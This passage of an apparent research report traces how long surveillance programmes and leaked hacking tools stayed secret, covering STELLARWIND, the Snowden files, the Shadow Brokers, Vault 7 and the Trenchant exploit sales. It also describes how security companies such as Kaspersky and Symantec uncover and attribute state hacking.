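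The NSA was already arranging to get a court order for the call records. After the New York Times article, one of the companies that supplied them had become uneasy about doing so on the president's authority alone, and wanted a court to compel it. Government lawyers based the application on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that lets the FBI demand business records. The court signed the first order on 24 May 2006, 13 days after the USA Today report, and renewed it about every 90 days, so collection continued without a break. The new order limited how many people could use the data and required more reporting to the Justice Department. The exposure of the eavesdropping had therefore led to a firmer legal basis for the call-records programme, but the order was secret too.

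Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, said that the company had fitted splitters to the fibre-optic cables in its San Francisco exchange. The splitters sent a copy of the internet traffic into a locked room that ordinary technicians could not enter. EFF used his statement and some of the company's wiring documents in a lawsuit against AT&T, *Hepting v. AT&T*. The documents showed what AT&T had built, but not which messages the NSA selected from the copied traffic or what it kept.

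Later documents supported both accounts. The inspector general's draft describes two companies that supplied call records from 2001 or 2002 onwards and a third that did so for a few months. It also describes a company that the NSA approached in early 2002 about security for the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. That company, which may have been Qwest, the main telephone company in Utah, eventually decided against taking part on the decision of its general counsel. To collect e-mail, the NSA sent its instructions directly to equipment on the companies' premises, which fits Klein's account of a locked room.

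### Why the reports of 2006 settled so little

Under this report's definition, the call-records programme was exposed in May 2006, when USA Today reported it, but most people could not be sure the newspaper was right. In August 2007 the Congressional Research Service still found the public information "limited and in some instances inconsistent". The National Security Archive (2013) attributes the uncertainty to the lack of leaked documents or official confirmation.

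The denials were carefully worded. On the day of the USA Today report, Bush said that the government was not trolling through the personal lives of millions of innocent Americans, which did not contradict the claim that it held their call records. BellSouth and Verizon disputed the report, and at the end of June the paper said it could not confirm that they had contracted to supply the data. In 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the El Paso Times that people thought the government was doing "massive data mining" but that its work was "surgical". His description fitted the eavesdropping, but the secret court's order for bulk call records was still in force.

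The lawsuits did not produce an answer either. In July 2007 a federal appeals court threw out a challenge to the eavesdropping because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. The judge in *Hepting* let that case go ahead, but in 2008 Congress ended it by giving the companies retroactive immunity. The same law, the FISA Amendments Act, allowed the NSA to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to this power, again because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had watched them. The proof was in classified files, which plaintiffs could not obtain without first winning the right to sue.

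In December 2008 Newsweek named Tamm, gave the programme's code name and described the collection of phone and e-mail records on "tens of millions of average Americans". In July 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies published a short summary of their review. It covered the eavesdropping Bush had admitted but referred to the rest only as "Other Intelligence Activities".

### How Snowden got the documents out

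Edward Snowden was working as a systems administrator at an NSA centre in Japan when the summary appeared. He says he noticed the phrase about other activities and searched for the classified version, but could not find it. In 2012 he moved to an NSA facility in Hawaii, where he was the only employee of an office for sharing information. There he searched for documents whose classification markings showed they were on the wrong system, and in one search he found the inspector general's draft on STELLARWIND.

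According to Barton Gellman, a journalist who worked with Snowden, the draft was there because a senior NSA official had visited Hawaii and the network had automatically made a temporary local copy of his personal files. A system administrator could open that copy without being on the strict list of people cleared for the programme.

Snowden has given conflicting accounts of when this happened. His memoir implies that he found the draft before leaving Japan in September 2010, but in an interview a month after the book's release he said he found it in Hawaii in 2012. The interview is more credible because it gives details that match Gellman's account. It is also unclear why he decided to leak. He told the New York Times that it was because of the draft, but he told a German broadcaster that the breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, testified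 to the Senate. Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper whether the NSA collected any kind of data at all on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered no.

Snowden approached the documentary film-maker Laura Poitras, the Guardian columnist Glenn Greenwald, and Gellman, who wrote for the Washington Post. Poitras and Greenwald met him in Hong Kong with Ewen MacAskill, a Guardian reporter. Snowden avoided the New York Times because it had held the wiretapping story, according to WGBH's *New York Times Editor Losing Snowden Scoop Really Painful* (2014), and his memoir confirms that the delay had angered him.

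The files were much harder to suppress because several journalists had them. In 2004 the White House had needed to persuade only a few editors at one newspaper to hold back a story. In 2013 editors in New York, Washington, London, Rio de Janeiro and Hamburg were working on the material, and any who held back a story risked losing it to another. The Guardian ran the first reports from its New York office, where American law gave it more protection than it had in Britain. That July, British officials watched the paper's staff in London destroy the computers that held the files, but the reporting continued from copies abroad.

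The editors did leave material out. The presentation on PRISM, for instance, had 41 slides, and the newspapers published only some of them.

### What changed in June 2013

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a four-page order from the secret court to a subsidiary of Verizon. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, describes its terms in *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2013). Every day for about 90 days, the company had to give the NSA the records of all calls with at least one end in the United States, including local calls. The order covered numbers, times and durations, but not content or customers' names. It also forbade the company to tell anyone.

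Clapper confirmed within a day that the order supported an intelligence programme, although the government had not confirmed the USA Today report in seven years. One likely reason is that Snowden's document carried a judge's name and a docket number, so a denial would soon have been disproved. Officials also wanted to argue that judges had approved the programme and Congress had known of it, which they could not do without admitting it existed. Over the next few months they declassified court opinions, testified at open hearings and published a 22-page legal defence.

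On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, through which the NSA collected the communications of foreign targets from companies such as Google, Facebook and Yahoo. According to the leaked slides, the first company joined in September 2007. Congress had debated and passed the underlying law in public, so outsiders knew that the NSA could demand data from companies, but not which companies it used or how the system worked. The first reports, based on the slides, said that the agency had direct access to the companies' servers, but the companies denied it. Officials acknowledged the collection within days.

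The draft history of STELLARWIND followed on 27 June, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning legal group (*Draft NSA IG Report*, 2013). Klein's evidence gained official support in August, when the government declassified a court opinion that discussed "upstream collection", the NSA's term for taking internet traffic in transit.

The Verizon order also gave some people the proof they needed to sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could challenge the programme and that Section 215 did not permit it. The House of Representatives came within 12 votes of defunding the programme in July 2013, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records in June 2015.

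### The lags compared

The table gives the lag in years for each part and the date of the event that ended it. The lags for the three parts of STELLARWIND are counted from Bush's authorisation in October 2001, and the lag for PRISM is counted from September 2007.

| Part | First credible report | Documentary proof | Official acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and e-mail content, without warrants | 4.2 (December 2005) | 11.7 (June 2013) | 4.2 (December 2005) |
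| Call records | 4.6 (May 2006) | 11.7 (June 2013) | 11.7 (June 2013) |
| Internet metadata | 7.2 (December 2008) | 11.7 (June 2013) | 11.7 (June 2013) |
| PRISM | 5.7 (June 2013) | 5.7 (June 2013) | 5.7 (June 2013) |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. December 2008 is the better date for the first report on the internet metadata, because Newsweek then mentioned e-mail records alongside phone records, although it gave few details. *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* suggests that nobody had reported on the metadata before June 2013. For the call records, the lag to proof would be seven years if measured from the first court order in May 2006. The government's acknowledgement in June 2013 covered only the collection under court orders. It did not confirm until that December, in a court declaration by an NSA official, that the bulk collection had begun on Bush's authority in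 October 2001, a lag of 12.2 years.

Documentary proof of the call records programme came seven years after the first report, and the programme continued with little change in between. The eavesdropping was the only part that officials admitted quickly. It came under court orders in January 2007, and a new law authorised it by that August. This suggests that a first report has much more effect when an official confirms it, even without documents.

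The warrantless eavesdropping, the call-records programme and PRISM were still running when journalists first described them, unlike SHAMROCK and the other three programmes exposed in the 1970s. The internet metadata programme was also running when Newsweek mentioned it, but it had closed about two years before documents proved it had existed.

All these disclosures came from insiders at the agencies or companies. NSA staff had complained internally without result, and members of Congress who knew about the eavesdropping had helped keep it out of the newspaper.

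### Did disclosure do harm?

The government argued in 2005 that publication would lead to deaths. Keller recalls Bush telling Sulzberger that he would have blood on his hands if there was another attack. In its memorandum, written three days after the article appeared, the NSA predicted that terrorists would probably switch to couriers, encryption and code words, and might plant false information once they suspected that the agency could intercept messages entering the country. It said they might eventually give up electronic communication altogether, which would leave the United States and its allies more open to surprise attack.

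In the same memorandum, the answer to whether adversaries had reacted to the article in their communications was "As of this date, no." This is weak evidence either way, since three days was too short for much to change. Critics of the government's case could also point out that terrorists already had good reason to expect interception. What they could learn from the article was that the NSA was not asking a court first, which mattered a great deal to Americans but much less to somebody planning an attack. Officials had also damaged their credibility by misleading the editors about what the programme collected.

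The argument resumed in 2013, involving far more documents. At an open House hearing that June, intelligence officials said the disclosures helped America's adversaries. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the files Snowden took concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with personal privacy. This is the most serious part of the case against him. A foreign target who learns which companies or tools the NSA uses can avoid them, and few disputed that PRISM had produced useful intelligence about terrorists.

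The case is much weaker for the documents on domestic collection. The Week's *3008 Selectors* argued that virtually nothing in the STELLARWIND draft damaged national security and that the government should have declassified it. The Verizon order mainly revealed that the NSA held everybody's call records, which a federal privacy board later found had done little to stop terrorism. *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report*, which is highly critical of him, accepts that there was a public-interest argument for leaking the draft. It objects that he went on copying files and that his memoir omitted the parts of the draft showing how narrowly the NSA had chosen whose calls and e-mails to collect.

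Outsiders cannot settle how much harm the leaks did overall, because the evidence of lost intelligence is classified. The government has an interest in overstating the damage, and the journalists have an interest in playing it down. The New York Times still changed its approach. In an interview that WGBH carried in 2014, its executive editor, Dean Baquet, said he had become "much, much, much more skeptical" of official requests not to publish.

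## What did the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 leaks reveal, and how late?

Snowden's files were mostly documents about what the NSA did. The next two big leaks, in 2016 and 2017, were about the software that American agencies used to break into computers. An anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put NSA hacking tools online. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released files on the CIA's tools under the name Vault 7.

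Such tools usually rely on a flaw in somebody else's software. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit, and a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a repair, called a patch, and the exploit stops working on every machine whose owner installs it. An agency that wants to keep using an exploit therefore has to hide the flaw from the maker as well as from its targets, which leaves everyone who uses the software open to attack by anyone else who finds the flaw.

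### The NSA's tools

The Shadow Brokers appeared in mid-August 2016, releasing samples of hacking tools and offering the rest to the highest bidder. They said the tools came from the Equation Group, a hacking team that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had described in 2015 and that researchers generally believe to be an NSA unit. Within a week, The Intercept had confirmed from Snowden's documents that the tools were real.

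The Shadow Brokers kept posting material for months. On 8 January 2017 the group published a list of its files, which showed that it had the NSA's "Eternal" exploits for Windows, including EternalBlue. Microsoft patched the flaws they exploited on 14 March. On 14 April the group released the exploits, ready to use.

WannaCry began four weeks later, on 12 May. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread by itself. It encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of machines and demanded a ransom. Its victims included British hospitals, the Russian interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, another attack that used the leaked tools, at billions of dollars each.

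Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years (the Daily Herald also ran the story, as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*). One compared using the exploit to "fishing with dynamite". At first it often crashed the computers it attacked, so operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the agency kept it secret.

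The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft, but the date of the warning is unclear. A former senior official said the government decided to alert the affected companies after the first release in August 2016, because the exploits had by then lost much of their intelligence value. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, dates the warning about EternalBlue and three related exploits to early 2017. His date fits the other events better, since the January listing would have shown the agency which exploits the group had, and Microsoft then cancelled its February patches and merged them with March's. Microsoft would not confirm or deny that the NSA was its source, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

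Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the government had handled the disclosure properly, except that no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was. Computer owners had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry, and many did not.

The theft probably took place in 2013 or soon after, about three years before the first release. Schneier places it in 2012 or 2013, based on the dates on the files and the tools' limited support for Windows 8. File dates can show only the earliest time the theft could have happened, but the lack of newer material suggests that the thief did not have access for much longer. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, a study for the Israeli security company Check Point, date the main set of leaked Windows tools to mid-2013, so those could not have been stolen in 2012.

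The tools still worked after that delay. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that people adapted one of the exploits to attack newer versions of Cisco's software.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. The group may have taken the files from a server that the NSA used to launch attacks, or found them on a remote computer where an NSA operator had left them by mistake. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had collected a huge quantity of classified data over the years, but the arrest became public only in October. Former officials said that his collection included tools identical to the leaked ones, but they did not know whether the group had got its copies from him. Schneier presumes, without offering proof, that Russia was behind the leak. Itkin and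 Cohen still called the Shadow Brokers a "mystery group" in February 2021.

### Rivals had some of the tools first

At least two Chinese hacking groups were using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, describes the later case. On 31 March 2016, a group Symantec calls Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA implant (software an intruder leaves on a computer to keep access to it). An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not release DoublePulsar until April 2017.

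Buckeye's version of the tool could run on newer editions of Windows than the leaked version could, so the group probably got it from a source other than the leak. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack, but could not confirm this.

Itkin and Cohen found an earlier case. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, had caught an exploit and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group known as APT31. Itkin and Cohen later compared it with an NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers released in April, and concluded that APT31's was a copy. Both exploits had the same arbitrary details, such as a meaningless pair of characters as the name of a document. APT31's version also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA had a reason to write that code,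 because another of its exploits used the same code and did work on Windows 2000.

Part of the copy dates from October 2014, almost 22 months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In this case the Chinese group had the NSA's actual files. It could have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target or on another network the group was watching, or it could have broken into the NSA's own infrastructure.

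APT31 and Buckeye used what they had and kept quiet about it. Publicity would have led to a patch, and then the exploit would have stopped working for them too. Rival states are therefore an unreliable exposure route for hacking tools, even when they have the evidence in hand. (It is not certain that either group knew the tools were American.)

These cases also weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret, which depends heavily on nobody else finding them. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said in 2017 that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, its former director, said about 90 per cent of the flaws discovered were reported to the companies concerned, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

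Schneier counted four zero-days in the April release that nobody had independently discovered before the NSA reported them. A reader of his blog objected that others might have discovered them without announcing it. Symantec later reported that since March 2016 Buckeye had been exploiting a flaw that two of those four exploits also used. Buckeye may have learned of the flaw by watching the NSA rather than discovering it independently, but Microsoft's customers were at risk either way.

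### The CIA's tools

WikiLeaks announced Vault 7 on 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch. The leak included nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget. The documents described tools for breaking into smartphones, computers and other internet-connected devices. By October WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools.

The first of the leak's three delays is the time between the tools' creation and their publication. The files dated from 2013 to 2016, so the oldest had stayed secret for about four years. The tools may be older than the files describing them, though, and security companies later linked some of the tools to hacking campaigns they were already tracking.

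The second delay is the time the CIA took to notice the theft. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry, concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016. The agency did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The CIA did not monitor what users did on the network where it developed its hacking tools. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on copying files to portable drives. Most of the tools were not compartmented, meaning that access was not limited to what each person's job required. Yet the network met all of the agency's security requirements at the time.

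The task force could not determine how much the employee had taken, and its estimate ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which were in a better protected folder. It admitted that if someone had stolen the data for a hostile state and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the systems the CIA used for its operations.

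The third delay is the time from publication to punishment. The Justice Department charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, with stealing the files and giving them to WikiLeaks. The jury at his first trial could not agree on those charges and in March 2020 convicted him only of contempt of court and making false statements, as FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* reports. A second jury convicted him of the main charges in July 2022, five years and four months after publication. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

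The prosecution also made the CIA's own account public, because the task force's report became evidence at the first trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department and released it in June 2020, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Without the trial, outsiders might not have learned that the agency had failed to notice the theft for a year. In an Associated Press report carried by the NZ Herald, Sean Roche, a former CIA official who testified, acknowledged that one network had a problem but called it "completely inaccurate" to say that the agency's people did not take security seriously.

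### The Trenchant case

Governments also buy hacking tools from private companies, whose employees can steal them too. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits only to the US government and its allies. One of its executives, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* uses court records to show how he stole the company's exploits.

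In April 2022 Williams, using the name John Taylor, approached Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys and resells exploits. He sold it a first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Over three years he sold eight components under contracts that promised him more than $4 million. He copied the code onto a portable drive from Trenchant's secure network, which had no connection to the internet. He kept selling even after he found that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

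Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software. Zetter thinks the FBI probably told the company. Williams became general manager the same month, and Trenchant had him oversee the person who ran its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no break-in. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company later fired. A colleague told the employee that Trenchant suspected him of leaking exploits, which he denies doing.

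Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, knowing the FBI was investigating the theft. Agents confronted him with the evidence later that summer, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The prosecution revealed the theft, but the court records do not describe the stolen tools, and the judge closed part of the sentencing hearing to the public. The Treasury, which imposed sanctions on Operation Zero the same day, said the firm had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, but did not identify the user.

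A week later Google announced that it had found a powerful set of 23 exploits for iPhones (Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026)). Google first saw a customer of a surveillance company using the toolkit in February 2025, and in July it saw suspected Russian spies using it against Ukrainians, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Chinese criminals later used it to steal money and cryptocurrency.

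Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, treats its American origin as definite and repeats TechCrunch's speculation that it leaked through the employee who sold tools to Russia. This goes further than the evidence, which is the word of two anonymous people. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it is still unclear how the toolkit got out. The court records do not identify the eight components, so outsiders cannot check whether Coruna was among them.

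### How long the thefts stayed hidden

The table counts from the earliest evidence that somebody had stolen or copied the tools to the date when the public learned of it.

| Tools | Earliest evidence of theft or copying | Owner learned | Public learned | Years hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools published by the Shadow Brokers | about 2013 | summer 2016 | August 2016 | about 3 |
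| NSA exploit copied by APT31 | October 2014 | not known | February 2021 | 6.3 |
| NSA implant used by Buckeye | March 2016 | not known | May 2019 | 3.1 |
| CIA tools in Vault 7 | spring 2016 | March 2017 | March 2017 | about 1 |
| Trenchant's exploits | April 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 3.5 |

The delay was shortest for Vault 7, where the thief wanted the files published. Williams and the two Chinese groups had reason to hide what they had, and the public found out only after investigators or security researchers discovered it. The Shadow Brokers' delay is harder to explain. They may have held the files for three years before publishing, or they may have got them late from somebody who had stolen them earlier.

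The table omits thefts that nobody has noticed. The CIA's admission is a good reason to think some exist, since the agency would have found no trace of a theft by someone working for a foreign state.

The leaked tools stayed secret for much less time than SHAMROCK, which took 30 years to come to light. EternalBlue was secret for at least about five years, and the oldest Vault 7 files for about four. But this comparison makes the leaks look quicker than they were. Software changes, so an exploit is only useful for a limited time, whereas a telegraph company could hand over telegrams in the same way for decades. The hacking programmes are also older than the tools that leaked. Itkin and Cohen trace related Equation Group exploits back to 2008, eight years before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

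### What stolen tools can show

A stolen exploit is very strong evidence of capability. Anyone with the skill can run it and see that it works, and the software's maker can confirm the flaw by patching it. After WannaCry, nobody could seriously dispute that EternalBlue worked, whereas outsiders had argued for years about what a single sentence in a Navy order showed about ECHELON.

Leaked tools reveal much less about how an agency has used them. The same exploit works against a terrorist's laptop and a journalist's, and the agency has no reason to store its list of targets with the code. The Vault 7 files were mainly manuals and some source code from a development network, where programmers built tools for others to use.

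In one notable exception, the Shadow Brokers' material identified a target. De Tomas Colatin records that it contained the working directory of an NSA analyst who was breaking into SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The files were not enough to determine whether the operation was lawful, because that would depend on who had authorised it and for what purpose.

Stolen tools are therefore a poor basis for a legal challenge. Unlike Verizon's customers after 2013, computer owners could not learn from EternalBlue whether the NSA had used it against them. The public argument after WannaCry was instead about policy, particularly whether the NSA should have told Microsoft about the flaw earlier.

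In 2014 the Obama administration overhauled the formal process by which American agencies decided when to disclose flaws. The leak did not reveal how that process had dealt with EternalBlue. Schneier wrote in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that he could not tell whether every flaw goes through the process.

The leak encouraged insiders to talk. After WannaCry, former NSA employees told the Washington Post that operators had needed approval for each target, and the public learned this only from them. They spoke anonymously and named no targets, and some were defending the agency's record. Similarly, a stolen copy of a frontier AI club's model could show outsiders what the model can do, but they would need records of its use to establish misuse.

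The best evidence about victims in these cases came from people defending computers against attack. Lockheed Martin detected the Chinese copy of the NSA's exploit, possibly in an attack on an American target. Symantec identified Buckeye's victims in Hong Kong and Belgium, and Google saw spies and criminals using Coruna.

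## How do security companies uncover state hacking, and what do they miss?

Security companies have software on many millions of computers, so they often see a state's hacking long before other outsiders do. Many employ researchers to work out which intrusions are connected, who is behind them and what the hackers want. This work, known in the industry as threat intelligence, has exposed operations that researchers link to the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and China. But the researchers need a victim's machine to examine, and the public learns what they found only if the company publishes it.

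### From odd traffic to a recovered implant

An investigation usually starts with something that looks wrong on a computer. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The United States and Israel had reportedly built the worm to wreck centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. F-Secure, a Finnish company, first found the spying tool Regin in early 2009, on a customer's server that kept crashing. Both discoveries owed much to luck, because the customers would have had no reason to complain if the tools had run smoothly.

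The investigation of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, is unusually well documented because the victims worked for a security company, Kaspersky. Early in 2023 its researchers noticed strange traffic on the Wi-Fi network at the company's Moscow headquarters. Colleagues' phones were contacting Apple's message servers, downloading a small attachment and then exchanging data with suspicious websites. The traffic stopped whenever a phone restarted.

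Kaspersky says its researchers took several months to find the software behind the odd traffic. They could not inspect the phones directly, so they made backups and compared the files' timestamps with the times of the suspicious connections. At those times, the phones had run a program that Apple had retired years before, and somebody had just emptied a folder for message attachments. The researchers assumed that the attackers could listen through the phones' microphones, so they met in person and put the phones in airplane mode.

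To catch the attachment, the researchers routed the infected phones' traffic through their own server and waited for another attack. The attackers' code normally deleted the attachment after use, so the researchers altered a few of its bytes on the way to the phone. This made the download fail but left the decryption key on the device. They eventually recovered the implant and four zero-days, which they reported to Apple.

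Few victims have the skill or time for this. Companies instead get most of their samples from antivirus programs that send back suspicious files, or from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file for many antivirus programs to check. Fortune (2016) reports that researchers at FireEye, an American security company, found malware there by chance that attacked simulated industrial equipment. A sample from VirusTotal is evidence that a tool exists, but it often includes no information about whose computer it came from.

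### From one sample to a campaign

Once researchers have a malware sample, they look for distinctive features, such as an unusual way of encrypting data or a spelling mistake, and search their archives for other files that share them. They also look for the servers the malware contacts. If the attackers have let a server's address lapse, researchers can register it themselves, so that infected machines connect to a server they control, known as a sinkhole.

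Kaspersky combined reports from its customers' computers with data from a sinkhole to count victims of the Equation Group, the suspected NSA unit. It found more than 500 in over 30 countries, but its *Equation Group* (2015) gives reasons to think this was a tiny part of the total. The version numbers of one implant ran up to 13, but the researchers had found only four major versions. Text left in some files contained what looked like an infection counter, which had risen by about 2,000 a month in 2008. If it did count infections and rose at a steady rate, the 500 known victims were equal to about one week of infections that year.

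Researchers can also find overlooked tools by searching old archives. In April 2026 the American company SentinelOne described fast16, sabotage software from 2005. Its researchers had been looking for the earliest Windows malware to use Lua, a small programming language also found in later state-built tools. They found a file that used Lua and referred to a driver called fast16.sys, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. The name had already appeared in the NSA material that the Shadow Brokers leaked.

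fast16 made small, systematic errors in the results of engineering and physics software. It also spread across the local network, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on a second computer would get the same wrong answer. It would not spread to machines running certain security products. These precautions help explain why nobody is known to have caught it in use.

Nobody explained what the Fast16 malware did until 2026, although the file had been available for years. infosecge's *fast16* says it had been on VirusTotal since 2016, and a timeline in VPN Central's *Fast16 malware manipulated nuclear weapons simulation data to sabotage test results* says researchers found it there in 2019. Costin Raiu, a former head of Kaspersky's research team, said in *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) that "pretty much everybody who looked at it before had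 missed it". Having a sample therefore doesn't guarantee exposure, because somebody also has to spend enough time studying it.

Grouping samples and intrusions into one campaign requires judgement. Shared code is better evidence than a shared flaw, because two groups can exploit the same flaw independently. Kaspersky (2026) drew this distinction when it studied Coruna, the iPhone toolkit. Two of Coruna's exploits used flaws from Operation Triangulation, but details of those flaws had been public for years. Kaspersky examined the code and found that one exploit was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that Coruna's four other exploits of that kind came from the same source code. It is confident that one author wrote them all.

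### Dating

Most programs carry a timestamp from when they were built, but their author can change it. Kaspersky dated two of the Equation Group's rarest modules to 2010 and 2013, but cautioned that these dates held only "if we are to trust" the timestamps. Researchers therefore look for other evidence, such as when somebody registered a server, when a file first appeared on VirusTotal or which versions of Windows a tool could attack. The start of an operation is harder to date than a tool because the oldest sample found is rarely the first that existed.

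Later discoveries tend to show that a programme began earlier than first thought. When Stuxnet came to light in 2010, its known versions dated from 2009. In 2013 Symantec described an older version that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal in November 2007, and traced preparations for the operation to 2005.

The dates can also show what attackers did after they were exposed. Coruna checks for the test version of Apple's software that fixed the flaws Kaspersky had reported, and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. Its developers therefore kept working for months after the first report on Triangulation, and at least two of the new exploits date from that period.

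### Attribution, and how it goes wrong

Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an operation, covers several claims that need different evidence. Code can show that the same people wrote two tools, but identifying the country, the agency or the official who gave the order usually takes other evidence.

The strongest public case by a company is probably Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which blamed a Chinese hacking group's thefts from 141 organisations on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant, an American company that investigates break-ins, had watched the hackers log in 1,905 times to the computers they used for attacks. In 97 per cent of those logins they used internet addresses in Shanghai and keyboards set to simplified Chinese. The unit's headquarters was in the same part of the city. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr objected that Mandiant had not seriously tested other explanations,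 such as another state working through Shanghai. The criticism of the method was fair, but the conclusion has held up well. In May 2014 the United States charged five named officers of the unit. China denied the accusation.

Kaspersky was more cautious about the Equation Group and named no country. But it listed code names that the programmers had forgotten to remove, including GROK, which also appears in NSA documents that Snowden leaked. It noted that the group had used two zero-days before they appeared in Stuxnet, and concluded that the group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same or working closely together.

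Shared exploits can mislead analysts, though. According to the same report, the Equation Group captured an exploit from the hackers behind Aurora and used it against government users in Afghanistan. Investigators traced Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, to China, so an analyst who relied on the exploit alone would have blamed the wrong country.

Attackers also plant false evidence. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of the malware matched a tool used by a North Korean group. Kaspersky showed that somebody had copied the matching data from the North Korean tool. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

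Operation Triangulation is still only partly solved. Kaspersky, which published its first report on the operation on 1 June 2023, did not say who was responsible. The same day, Russia's security service, the FSB, said that American intelligence had infected several thousand iPhones, including those of foreign diplomats in Russia, and accused Apple of helping the NSA. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) reports that the NSA declined to comment and Apple denied the charge. In The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices*, the Russian security expert Oleg Shakirov calls such statements "quasi-attribution" because they are fairly specific but lack technical detail.

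The evidence for an American link is now stronger. Kaspersky says Coruna and Triangulation share an author, and the two former L3Harris employees say Trenchant built at least part of Coruna. If both claims are right, an American contractor probably wrote some of the code used against Kaspersky's staff. CyberScoop also reports that iVerify, a phone security company, has "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked American government tool. But Trenchant also sells to American allies, and several unrelated groups have used Coruna, so this evidence doesn't identify who attacked Kaspersky. Nobody has produced evidence that Apple helped.

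### The decision to publish

A company that has identified a hacking campaign may keep its findings private. Publishing them warns the attackers, who will change their tools and servers, and the researchers may then be unable to track them. The victim may be a customer who wants the attack kept secret. Companies also sell detailed reports to subscribers, who would pay less if everyone could read them.

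Publishing a discovery lets other people check their own machines. After its first report on Triangulation, Kaspersky released a free tool that searched a phone's backup for traces of the attack, and further victims came forward. Publishing is also good advertising, and it brings in other researchers, which was one of the reasons Kaspersky gave for describing the Equation Group.

F-Secure had a sample of the spying tool Regin in 2009 and other companies had found more by 2012, but the public heard nothing until Symantec published a report in November 2014. The Intercept then linked the tool to GCHQ's break-in at Belgacom, the Belgian telephone company. Ronald Prins, whose Dutch company Fox-IT had helped clean up Belgacom's network, told Mashable that companies had not wanted to interfere with NSA and GCHQ operations. F-Secure's Mikko Hyppönen said that customers had asked his company to keep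 quiet. If both men were right, companies kept a Western spying tool secret for years, partly for political reasons and partly for business ones.

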